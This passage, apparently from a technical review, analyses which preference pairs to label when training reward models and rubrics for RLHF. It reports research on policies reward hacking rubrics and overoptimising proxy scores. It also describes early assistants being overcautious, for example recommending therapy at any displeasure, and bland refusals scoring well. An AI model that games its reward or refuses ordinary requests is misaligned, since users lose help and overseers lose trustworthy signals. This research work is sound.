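If β = 0.1 and the desired policy should produce an output 100 times as often as the reference policy does, that output would still be 0.63 times as common among the ideal rejected outputs as in the reference policy, before rescaling. The ideal rejected outputs are then close to ordinary outputs from the reference policy, which fits the flat stretch that Xiao and colleagues found.

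Pan and colleagues tested their claim on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used a strong reward model to rank five answers per prompt, then varied one side of the pair at a time. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the untrained policy scored 12.7%.

| Quality of the answer that varies | As the preferred answer, against the worst | As the rejected answer, against the best |
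|---|---|---|
| Worst | | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | |

Improving the preferred answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. In a further test, the win rate rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers stayed the same and worse rejected answers widened the gap. It rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points when both answers were better and the gap stayed about the same.

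Here, pairing the best answer with the second best worked nearly as well as pairing it with the worst, unlike in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. This may be because the five answers came from several sources, so even the top two may have differed clearly. The results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who started from the same model and found little further benefit once the preferred outputs were as good as the policy's own. They averaged scores over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code, whereas the gains in the table come from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge rates general helpfulness. The corresponding gain on grade-school mathematics was only about one point.

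### Why reward models may need different pairs

A second theorem by Pan and colleagues suggests caution. If the preferred outputs are fixed and the rejected ones keep coming from the policy being trained, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as imitating the preferred outputs with a KL penalty, because the push away from the policy's own outputs averages out to zero, to a first approximation. In their test, this form of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation.

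An excellent preferred output can help a policy simply by giving it an example to copy. A reward model doesn't get this benefit, because its loss depends only on the difference between two scores. The results of Pan and colleagues therefore don't show that the preferred output's quality matters as much for reward models as for policies.

Pairs of strong answers also have a disadvantage under DPO that doesn't apply to reward models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on two similar answers can make both less likely, because the loss falls as long as the rejected answer loses more probability than the preferred one. A reward model assigns scores rather than probabilities, so lowering both scores does no harm.

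AI judges add a problem that affects both kinds of training. The judge used by Melikidze and colleagues gave the two answers in a MaxMinLCB pair average marks of 4.86 and 4.68 out of 5. Both marks are close to the maximum, so many of the judge's choices may have been noise or a matter of style. The poor results of strong pairs could therefore be due as much to the judge's limits as to the low value of comparing strong answers. More useful labels might have come from a domain expert or from a judge working from detailed criteria, such as the rubrics that Zhang and colleagues refine on pairs of strong outputs.

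None of these experiments tracked true quality as the policy moved away from its starting point, which Gao and colleagues did using a gold reward model. We can't tell from a benchmark score after one training run whether quality would collapse under harder optimisation. RewardBench 2 has a similar limitation, since it gives reward models little credit for ordering excellent answers correctly.

### What wide pairs leave unlearned

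Suppose the developer in the antibiotics example buys three labels: A beats G, B beats H and C beats J. Each label ranks a high-tier answer above a low-tier one, but none compares A, B and C with each other. The reward model has to infer their order from whatever features separate good answers from bad.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training minimises the error in predicted preferences, averaged over the pairs that occur in the data. Even with unlimited labels and a correct model, this training guarantees the right probabilities only for those pairs. With limited labels, how fast the scores become accurate depends on the margins between the outputs and on how well the comparisons connect the outputs to each other.

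Comparing two strong outputs, A and B, with the same weaker output, G, can indirectly show which is better. If A beats G more often than B does, A is probably better than B. But this takes far more labels than comparing A with B directly. Suppose A is 0.41 points above B, so that 60% of judges prefer it, and G is three points below B. Then 97% of judges prefer A to G, and 95% prefer B to G. By the formula for label information, ranking A and B through G takes about 1,800 labels, whereas comparing them directly takes about 65.

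Labels within the high tier have the opposite weakness, because they don't establish that the high tier is better than the low tier. If a developer compared high-tier outputs only with each other and low-tier outputs only with each other, adding a constant to every score in one tier would not change the predicted probabilities for any of those comparisons. The labels would fit equally well whether the reward model placed the high tier above or below the low tier, though features shared across the tiers might still lead it to the correct order.

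By the earlier calculation, mistakes across tiers lower the win rate much more than mistakes within the high tier. Comparing strong outputs with weaker ones can therefore achieve most of the available gain, provided the weaker ones include the kinds of bad output that the reward model overrates. Pairs whose rejected outputs all have low proxy scores would not correct these errors.

### Mixing wide and close pairs

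Pang and colleagues looked for a way to use both kinds of pair. In UltraFeedback, where an AI judge rated the answers, about half of the pairs differed by less than one point. When the researchers trained on 5,000 pairs at a time, DPO gave worse results the closer the ratings within each pair were. Their method, MixDPO, therefore sorts the pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest, applies DPO to those with large gaps, and then fine-tunes the policy to imitate the preferred answer in the roughly 7,400 closest pairs.

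On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate of a policy based on Llama-3-8B from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but on Arena-Hard the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The balance between the two stages also mattered, as the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 3.8% when Pang and colleagues treated about half of all pairs as close.

MixDPO shows that the preferred answers in close pairs can be useful examples to imitate, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are useful, because imitation doesn't use the rejected answer. Close pairs also aren't necessarily pairs of strong outputs, since two poor answers can have similar ratings.

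*The Flip Side of RLHF* applies a similar schedule to reward models. Its method keeps updating a reward model on the policy's outputs. At first it uses only outputs that score well above or below the level expected for the prompt, then it lowers the threshold until it uses all of them. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. However, the reward model's own scores determine which outputs are treated as good, so the method collects no new labels and can't expose an output like J that the reward model confidently overrates.

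With a fixed label budget, even a small share of close pairs could provide much of the information about how strong outputs rank. In the example with A and B, a label that compares them directly gives 26 times as much information about their order as a label that compares either one with the weak output. If the developer used a tenth of the labels to compare A and B directly, those labels would give nearly three times as much information about their order as all the rest combined.

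It therefore seems sensible to spend most labels on comparing strong outputs with ordinary ones from the current policy, and with some that the reward model scores highly but whose quality is doubtful. A smaller share can go to pairs of strong outputs that differ in substance and that judges can tell apart consistently. The best size for that share is an open question, which an experiment with a gold reward model could test by fixing the number of labels, varying the mix of pairs, and measuring gold scores at several levels of KL divergence.

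## Obtaining high-quality outputs to label

The starting policy rarely produces strong outputs. To get enough of them to label, a developer can sample many outputs and keep those with the highest proxy scores, take outputs from a stronger model, or rewrite the policy's own. Outputs from a stronger model are better on average, but a reward model can learn the wrong things from them.

### Sampling, borrowing and rewriting

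Best-of-n requires only the policy and a reward model. It reduces the number of outputs that must be judged to find each excellent one, but increases the number that must be sampled, because an imperfect reward model discards some excellent outputs. The table below assumes that true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, which gives a ranking accuracy of 75%.

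| n | Kept outputs that are in the best 1% | Draws per such output | Outputs to judge per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 7% | 150 | 15 |
| 100 | 24% | 420 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 2,100 | 2 |

Moderate values of n are cheapest if generating an output costs one cent and judging one costs one dollar. At these prices, obtaining an output from the best 1% costs about $101 with random sampling, $17 with n = 10, $9 with n = 100 and $23 with n = 1,000.

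The calculation fails if errors depend on quality, as in the antibiotics example, where best-of-100 nearly always returns the worst answer. Someone therefore still has to judge whether the outputs that best-of-n keeps belong in the high tier. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In several cases in its experiments, DPO did worse with the best and worst of six outputs, as picked by a reward model, than with two outputs picked at random.

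A stronger model can supply high-tier outputs with a single sample. Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy, whose answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model, only 4% to 11% of the time. A typical Qwen3-8B answer would therefore fall in or near the top tenth of the starting policy's answers. This option is less useful to a developer whose policy is already among the strongest available.

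Rewriting changes one thing in an existing answer, so that the two versions differ mainly in that respect. But when a labeler prefers an answer to a damaged copy of it, the label may show only that deleting content does harm. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a good answer must check the options in two separate steps. Removing both steps from a two-step answer leaves only "Answer: (C)", which a judge will rate lower, so the two steps look necessary. But a new answer could point out in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and it would be just as good. Adding a comparison that starts from such an independent answer raised the accuracy of the paper's grading criteria from 76.1% to 79.2%, averaged over nine sets of preference pairs.

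### Learning the source instead of the quality

Suppose a stronger model opens every answer with a summary and the policy never does. If the stronger model's answer wins every comparison with the policy's, the reward model can fit all the labels by rewarding summaries. The policy then learns to write summaries and may get no better at answering. Verhoeven and colleagues found this shortcut in human preference data.

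Developers can test for such shortcuts by planting one. In *RRM* (2024), researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data, then to some of the best-of-n candidates, regardless of quality. The phrase misled an ordinary reward model more easily than one trained with the paper's more robust method.

*DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length and tone while keeping the content, then measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If the lead becomes negative, the original preference depended on style. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a team with a chatbot in production compares length, formatting and emoji use in preferred and rejected answers. These checks catch only the features that the developer thinks to vary or count.

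Drawing both answers in a pair from the stronger model removes this shortcut, because a style they share cancels out of the score difference. But if the stronger model always gets the diagnosis right, the reward model won't learn from these labels that a wrong diagnosis is bad, and the policy may produce many wrong diagnoses.

Reweighting the labels can correct for some of the mismatch between the labelled outputs and the policy's outputs. But the method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) requires the probability of each labelled output under the model that generated it, which may not be available for outputs from an outside model.

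### Ordinary reward models on health prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labelled outputs directly. For each of 5,000 health prompts in the training set, they sampled two answers from the starting policy or two from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the labels. They then trained the policy against that reward model with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several outputs for the same prompt.

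The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to Qwen3-8B's, along with scores on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to health questions against criteria from physicians.

| Training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Reward model, on-policy labels | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, labels on Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
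| Reward model, both sets of labels | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Imitating Gemini's answers, no reward model | 25.8% | 0.300 or 0.309 |

(The paper gives two different HealthBench scores for imitation.)

Labels on the stronger model's answers did worse than on-policy labels on both measures, though they still doubled the starting policy's win rate. Using both sets raised the win rate by 3.9 points over on-policy labels alone but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model learned no real medical ability from the off-policy answers, only superficial features that an AI judge favors.

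That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the combined set had about twice as many labels. Some or all of the higher win rate may come from the extra data. A fair test under a fixed label budget would compare 5,000 on-policy labels with 2,500 from each source. The gaps in win rate are also only about two standard errors if each was measured on 1,000 test prompts, before allowing for differences between training runs.

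Gemini's answers may also have given a poor result because both answers in each pair came from Gemini. The reward model was therefore trained on few of the policy's typical mistakes, and many of the pairs were probably hard to judge. Pairs of strong answers did badly for the same reasons in most of the pairing experiments. Zhang and colleagues did not try pairing a Gemini answer with one of the policy's own, which would have supplied the missing contrast but also allowed the reward model to learn to recognise the source.

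Experiments with DPO give mixed results. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that pairs from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model worked much better than on-policy pairs for a Mistral model with little previous post-training, but worse for two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also finds that off-policy pairs work better early in preference training than later. A policy that still has a lot to learn may gain enough from better examples to outweigh their mismatch with its own outputs. The type of task matters too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy pairs help mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and less on creative writing.

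### Millions of pairs from many sources

With enough data, off-policy labels can train strong general-purpose reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models on those with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The best Qwen-based model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier model with 70 billion. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion, averaged 70.9, slightly above GPT-4o.

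The team credits careful selection as well as scale. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of labels, using search engines and running code where necessary. The team then tested the current reward model on these verified pairs and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool for language models to label. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the reward model ranked wrongly, but only one for a pair it ranked correctly with 90% confidence. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions more without human help.

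This is compatible with the health experiment, which used about one five-thousandth as many off-policy pairs. When answers come from many different models, the style of any one source also predicts the winning answer less reliably. Zhang and colleagues accept that off-policy labels can work at this scale, but point out that specialised fields such as medicine rarely have so much data.

However, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model with high benchmark scores can still do poorly in reinforcement learning if it was built on a different base model from the policy or trained on prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning. For a developer who can buy a few thousand labels, it seems most useful to use such an existing reward model as a first filter for best-of-n and spend the new labels on the policy's own outputs.

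### Turning strong pairs into a rubric

Zhang and colleagues propose using strong off-policy answers to write rubrics instead of training a reward model on them. A rubric is a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for a single prompt. A language model, the verifier, checks each criterion, and the reward is

Σ w_i · V_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of criterion i and V_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A stylistic habit that no criterion mentions earns no reward directly, so the rubric should be less sensitive to where the example answers came from.

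A rubric written from the prompt alone tends to list basic requirements, and two strong answers will often meet all of them and tie. The method refines the rubric as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer in a pool of candidates with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what separates them, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
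4. The new rubric goes back to step 2, where it may put two different answers at the top.

In their medical example, a girl has repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, a history of decongestant use, chills, double vision when looking sideways, and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, call it an emergency, and recommend intravenous antibiotics. The initial rubric has nine criteria with a total weight of 20. Both answers meet every criterion except the one for a reminder to seek medical care, so each scores 18 out of 20.

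The first answer also calls for an urgent CT or MRI scan, and the second doesn't. GPT-4.1 therefore adds a criterion, with weight 2, that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. It adds another, with weight 1, about other cranial nerves that the clot may affect. After these and some smaller changes, the first answer scores 25 out of 27 and the second 22.

Requiring the scan makes medical sense, but the example also shows how much depends on GPT-4.1's judgement. The second answer explains more fully how the infection could have spread from the tear duct, but it earns no extra credit for that under the new rubric. GPT-4.1 receives both answers without a label on which is better, so the method uses no preference labels. Its results are more relevant to which outputs to compare than to how useful it is to label them.

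### Good, great and diverse pairs

Zhang and colleagues varied the answers that GPT-4.1 used to refine the rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool had 16 answers per prompt from 16 leading models. The table shows percentage win rates against Qwen3-8B, with health and finance benchmark scores in brackets.

| Training | General prompts, filtered | General prompts, LMArena | Health | Finance |
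|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great answers | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 (0.300) | 26.0 (0.222) |
| Initial rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 (0.300) | 37.2 (0.269) |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 (0.291) | 39.1 (0.269) |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 (0.316) | 42.2 (0.284) |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 (0.335) | 48.9 (0.296) |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 (0.351) | 49.6 (0.302) |

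The order is the same in every column from the initial rubric down, except for the benchmark score for one good pair in health. Great pairs beat good ones by 3 to 4 points on three sets of prompts but by only 0.3 on the fourth. Repeating the refinement helped at least as much in health and finance. Diversity added 3 points in health and a point or less elsewhere, which is within the margin of error for a single comparison.

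On the health tasks, rubrics beat ordinary reward models only after several rounds. Their win rate with one great pair was no better than that of on-policy labels (26.5% against 26.8%), but four diverse pairs raised it to 34.4% and gave a much higher HealthBench score.

These experiments don't show that two strong answers make the best comparison. No run used four good pairs, and none compared a great answer with one of the policy's own.

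To find out why great pairs helped, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. High-tier pairs came from Qwen3-8B and low-tier pairs from the starting policy.

| Rubric | High tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
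| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the best evidence for the theory that accuracy at the top matters most. The great pair led to rubrics that were more accurate in the high tier and less accurate in the low tier, and it produced better policies. In the last two rows, diverse pairs gave the best policies, but with slightly lower accuracy in the high tier and slightly higher accuracy in the low tier. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because both accuracy differences are small.

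The test counts ties as errors, so a rubric can score below 50% without being worse than guessing. Suppose the initial rubric tied on 35% of high-tier pairs and ordered 62% of the others correctly. Its accuracy would be 40%. Cutting the ties to 21% would raise this to 49%, even if the rubric still ordered only 62% of the untied pairs correctly. The rubrics' higher accuracy on high-tier pairs may therefore come only from having fewer ties.

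Breaking ties is still useful, since a policy learns nothing from a group of outputs with identical rewards. When every sampled output meets a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) adds up to three finer criteria that only some of them meet. Summing the weights of the criteria an answer meets also causes ties, because two answers that fail different criteria can have the same total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) instead estimates an answer's quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures, which raised the average score over four test sets by 1.7 points.

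In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, the win rates and benchmark scores of policies trained with the initial rubric or with one refinement peaked early and then fell quickly. With four diverse pairs, both measures stayed high for much longer before overoptimisation set in, so refinement delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues did this on purpose, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model, so that disagreement between two judges would not affect the comparison. But a rubric can then earn a higher win rate by matching GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench and finance benchmarks use experts' criteria, so they are better evidence of real improvement.

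### Tests and criticism from 2026

Two later papers use the method as a baseline, and both find that it beats rubrics written from the prompt alone. In *Rubrics on Trial*, refinement raised average accuracy on nine sets of preference pairs from 71.1% to 76.0%. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a different model wrote the rubrics, refinement raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 74.0% but lowered it on sets that tested coding, safety and difficult chat questions. The two papers share a lead author, so they are not fully independent replications.

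Both also trained policies, and much of the gain came from longer answers. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Initial rubric | Refined rubric | Initial rubric, length-controlled | Refined rubric, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics on Trial* | 35.5% | 46.4% | 31.9% | 35.7% |
| *RubricArmor* | 32.9% | 40.0% | 30.2% | 31.9% |

Correcting for length shrinks the advantage of refinement from 10.9 points to 3.8 in one test and from 7.1 to 1.7 in the other. *RubricArmor* also reports results on the hardest HealthBench questions for three policies trained on general prompts. Refined rubrics beat initial ones by less than one point out of 100 on average. Compared with the untrained policies, completeness improved for all three and communication quality declined.

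Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much stronger form in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their team shares three members with Zhang and colleagues' team. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, using rubrics from a public collection and a verifier that agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

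The likely cause is that rubrics tend to reward including content more than avoiding errors. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or bloated. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on content that should be present, so gains on it may overstate how much better the answers are.

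A weak verifier makes reward hacking worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the score kept rising.

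These results don't directly refute Zhang and colleagues, whose refined rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues did not test. Zhang and colleagues' policies also improved according to a judge that wasn't given a rubric, perhaps because they started from a base model with more room to improve. But comparing great answers may do little to fix the imbalance, because two excellent answers contain few serious mistakes for a rubric to prohibit. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes to their health rubrics, good pairs accounted for 67% of error corrections and 57% of new penalties and prohibitions, while great pairs more often led to criteria being split into finer parts.

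*RubricArmor* deliberately searches for bad answers that a rubric overrates. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, a second model confirms the failure without seeing the rubric, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric that checks only for "Paris" would give full marks to an answer that puts Paris in Asia. Here too, overrated bad answers were more useful than additional good ones. The method averaged 77.1% accuracy, against 74.0% for refinement on strong pairs and 72.8% when the model wrote answers that met the rubric without deliberate faults.

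Other work combines strong answers with the policy's own. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a rubric drawn only from a teacher model's answers can describe an excellent solution but miss the student's errors, so its method shows the rubric writer several teacher answers together with the student's current ones. *QUBRIC* (2026) similarly writes criteria by contrasting a teacher's answer with a weaker one from the policy.

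Training on the policy's own outputs also matters when using a rubric. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained a student model to match a teacher that saw either a rubric or a reference answer. When trained on its own outputs, the student scored 0.043 higher on HealthBench with the rubric than with the reference answer. Training on the teacher's outputs removed this advantage and left the student slightly worse than before training.

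A developer buying preference labels could apply the same idea by pairing a strong answer from another model with one of the policy's own high-scoring answers. Rewriting both in a common style would make the source harder to recognise. Some labels should still go to pairs where both answers come from the policy, because the reward model can't rank those correctly by telling the two sources apart.

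## Collecting new labels as the policy improves

If training succeeds, the starting policy's best outputs are middling or poor by the trained policy's standards, and so are the outputs that were labeled. For example, if a policy is trained to β = 0.05 against an accurate reward model with uniform scores, an output that beats 90% of the starting policy's outputs beats only 14% of the trained policy's. The trained policy's best tenth corresponds to the starting policy's best 0.5%, and 1,000 random pairs from the starting policy contain only about ten outputs that good.

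The usual remedy is to collect labels in rounds:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels collected so far.
2. Train the policy against it.
3. Sample pairs of outputs from the trained policy and have judges label them.
4. Refit the reward model, with or without the older labels, and repeat.

Developers have known about this loop for years, but *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations collected labels only once, from a fixed policy.

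The loop finds overrated outputs even if nobody knows in advance which ones they are. In the antibiotics example, 15% of random pairs from the reference policy contain one of the two overrated answers, I or J, and a better one. The share is 49% among random pairs of the answers that best-of-10 keeps, and an accurate judge's label on any pair in that 49% would contradict the reward model.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

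The AI company Anthropic tried the loop with human judges early on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The largest reward models and policies had 52 billion parameters.

Two tests suggested that the reward models were less reliable at high scores. First, their accuracy was lower on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and it fell further as the threshold rose. Second, the researchers split the labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did. The second test can miss errors that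 both reward models share.

Bai and colleagues thought the cause was too few labels on high-scoring replies. They gave two other possible reasons for the first result: good replies may be harder to tell apart, and two high-scoring replies will usually have similar scores.

The team then collected labels on better replies. The base set had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of replies from the initial model. A second set had 52,000 comparisons of replies chosen by rejection sampling (best-of-n, usually with n = 16). The online set had 22,000 comparisons of replies from trained policies, which the team replaced roughly once a week for five weeks. A reward model trained on all three sets correctly ordered 74% of held-out pairs from the base set, 70% from the rejection-sampling set and 67% from the online set.

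These accuracies don't show where additional labels would help most. Replies from better policies may be closer in quality, which would lower the accuracy of even an ideal reward model. The online set also supplied only 19% of the helpfulness labels. Separating the two explanations would require comparing accuracy on pairs with the same gap in quality.

The equal-budget test is more informative. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets, then trained a policy against each with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. So for the same number of labels, collecting two thirds of them on improved models' replies instead of the initial model's produced a better policy.

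The test can't show that the replies' higher quality was the reason. The newer replies were also more like those the final policy would write, came from more varied sources, and probably included more of the replies that the reward model overrated. The two policies trained on different prompts, because the prompts for reinforcement learning came partly from each set of comparisons. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality probably improved, which would favour the later labels. No run used only the newest labels, so the best mix of old and new labels remains unknown.

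The loop also did not make the reward model's predictions reliable. Even with all three sets, the reward model overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer the trained policies. A significant part of the overestimate arose because the crowdworkers' conversations with the policies differed from those the reward model scored.

### Labels that only showed what to avoid

For harmlessness, the same team asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two replies. Choosing the worse reply gives the same information about a pair as choosing the better one, but the conversation then continued from the worse reply and drifted towards worse behaviour. Bai and colleagues explain that, as a result, the models never learned from the labels beyond the first turn what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The team collected 44,000 of these comparisons, nearly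 all on replies from the initial model and none on replies from the weekly policies.

Early policies gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the labelled data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within its range. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They wanted replies that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

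This is a warning against spending all the labels in the low tier, since labels that rule out bad replies may leave a bland refusal as the safest way to score well. It is weaker evidence for labelling the high tier, because the team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changed the balance between two aims without adding high-tier labels. If judges consider a plain refusal the least harmful reply, labelling more good replies will not teach the policy to do anything else unless the judges are given a different definition of a good reply.

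### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues simulated the loop with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. In each of four rounds, the judge labelled pairs of outputs for 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. They varied what carried over from one round to the next and repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

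| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All so far; an equal-sized sample from every round; newest only | All labels did best, and the sample slightly beat newest only |
| Reward model | Newest; average or minimum of all models' scores; averaged weights | Similar results with small reward models; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
| Starting policy | Original policy; last round's policy; a blend | Restarting from the original policy was the most robust |

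Gold scores improved by smaller amounts each round and, for most methods, levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every setting. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy.

In the settings that used only the newest labels, the first and fourth reward models each learned from labels on 1,000 prompts, and the policies trained against them started from the same place. The main difference was that the first model's labels covered the original policy's outputs, while the fourth's covered an optimised policy's outputs. The fourth model withstood optimisation much better. This result agrees with Anthropic's equal-budget test, and the comparison avoids the problem of changing crowdworkers.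 However, producing the optimised policy took three earlier rounds of labels, and the comparison used only four seeds.

The researchers didn't compare four rounds of labels with an equally large set collected at once from the original policy, so the advantage of keeping every label comes partly from four times as much training data. The loop also left errors in the tail. Average scores can hide these errors, so Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, and they did so fastest in the first round.

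Starting each round from the last round's policy was risky because overoptimisation in early rounds was hard to undo. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's outputs had also become less varied, which left less room to improve. Blending the last policy with its own starting point led to steady gains, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

### How far to move between rounds

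New labels are most useful if they arrive before the policy has moved far beyond the responses that the old labels cover. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared labeling schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy. A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, simulated the judges. The offline method collected all its labels from the starting policy. The periodic method sampled from a new policy after every 25,600 labels and retrained on everything collected so far. The online method updated the policy and its own reward model after every 64 labels.

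The periodic and online methods did much better than the offline one. A version of the online method that also chose which outputs to compare did best. It drew 16 outputs per prompt, used 100 small networks to predict the result of each possible comparison, and collected a label for the pair on which the networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it did as well as the offline method did with 200,000. The often-quoted thousandfold reduction in labels is an extrapolation to a million labels.

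That tenfold saving comes from the combination of the new schedule, the choice of pairs, and a change to the training rule that stopped online training from collapsing. Comparing the periodic and offline methods best isolates the effect of the schedule, because the two are otherwise similar. Asghari and colleagues add that shorter periods help more but require more retraining. The simulated judge also graded the final policies, so the gain could be smaller with human labels.

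A production team at Meta learned to limit the size of each step from one version to the next after a failure. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team sampled new conversations, had annotators rank pairs of replies, retrained its reward models and trained the next version. For the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies above those from the previous version 70.7% of the time on user conversations. That was higher than the usual 50% to 65%, but the rate on internal conversations was only 43.7%. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%.

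The team concluded that it had overfitted the reward model. It now aims for a win rate of 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions restored the upward trend in engagement. The evidence for the 65% limit is one clear failure and a handful of successes, all judged by engagement, which is not the same as true quality.

A limit of 65% allows very little optimisation per round. Even best-of-2, which keeps the higher-scoring of two random outputs, exceeds it, because the output it keeps beats a third random output 67% of the time by the reward model's own scores. But the optimisation accumulates over rounds. If a policy learned to reproduce best-of-2 exactly, and best-of-2 were then applied to the new policy, ten such rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original policy, provided the reward model's ranking stayed the same.

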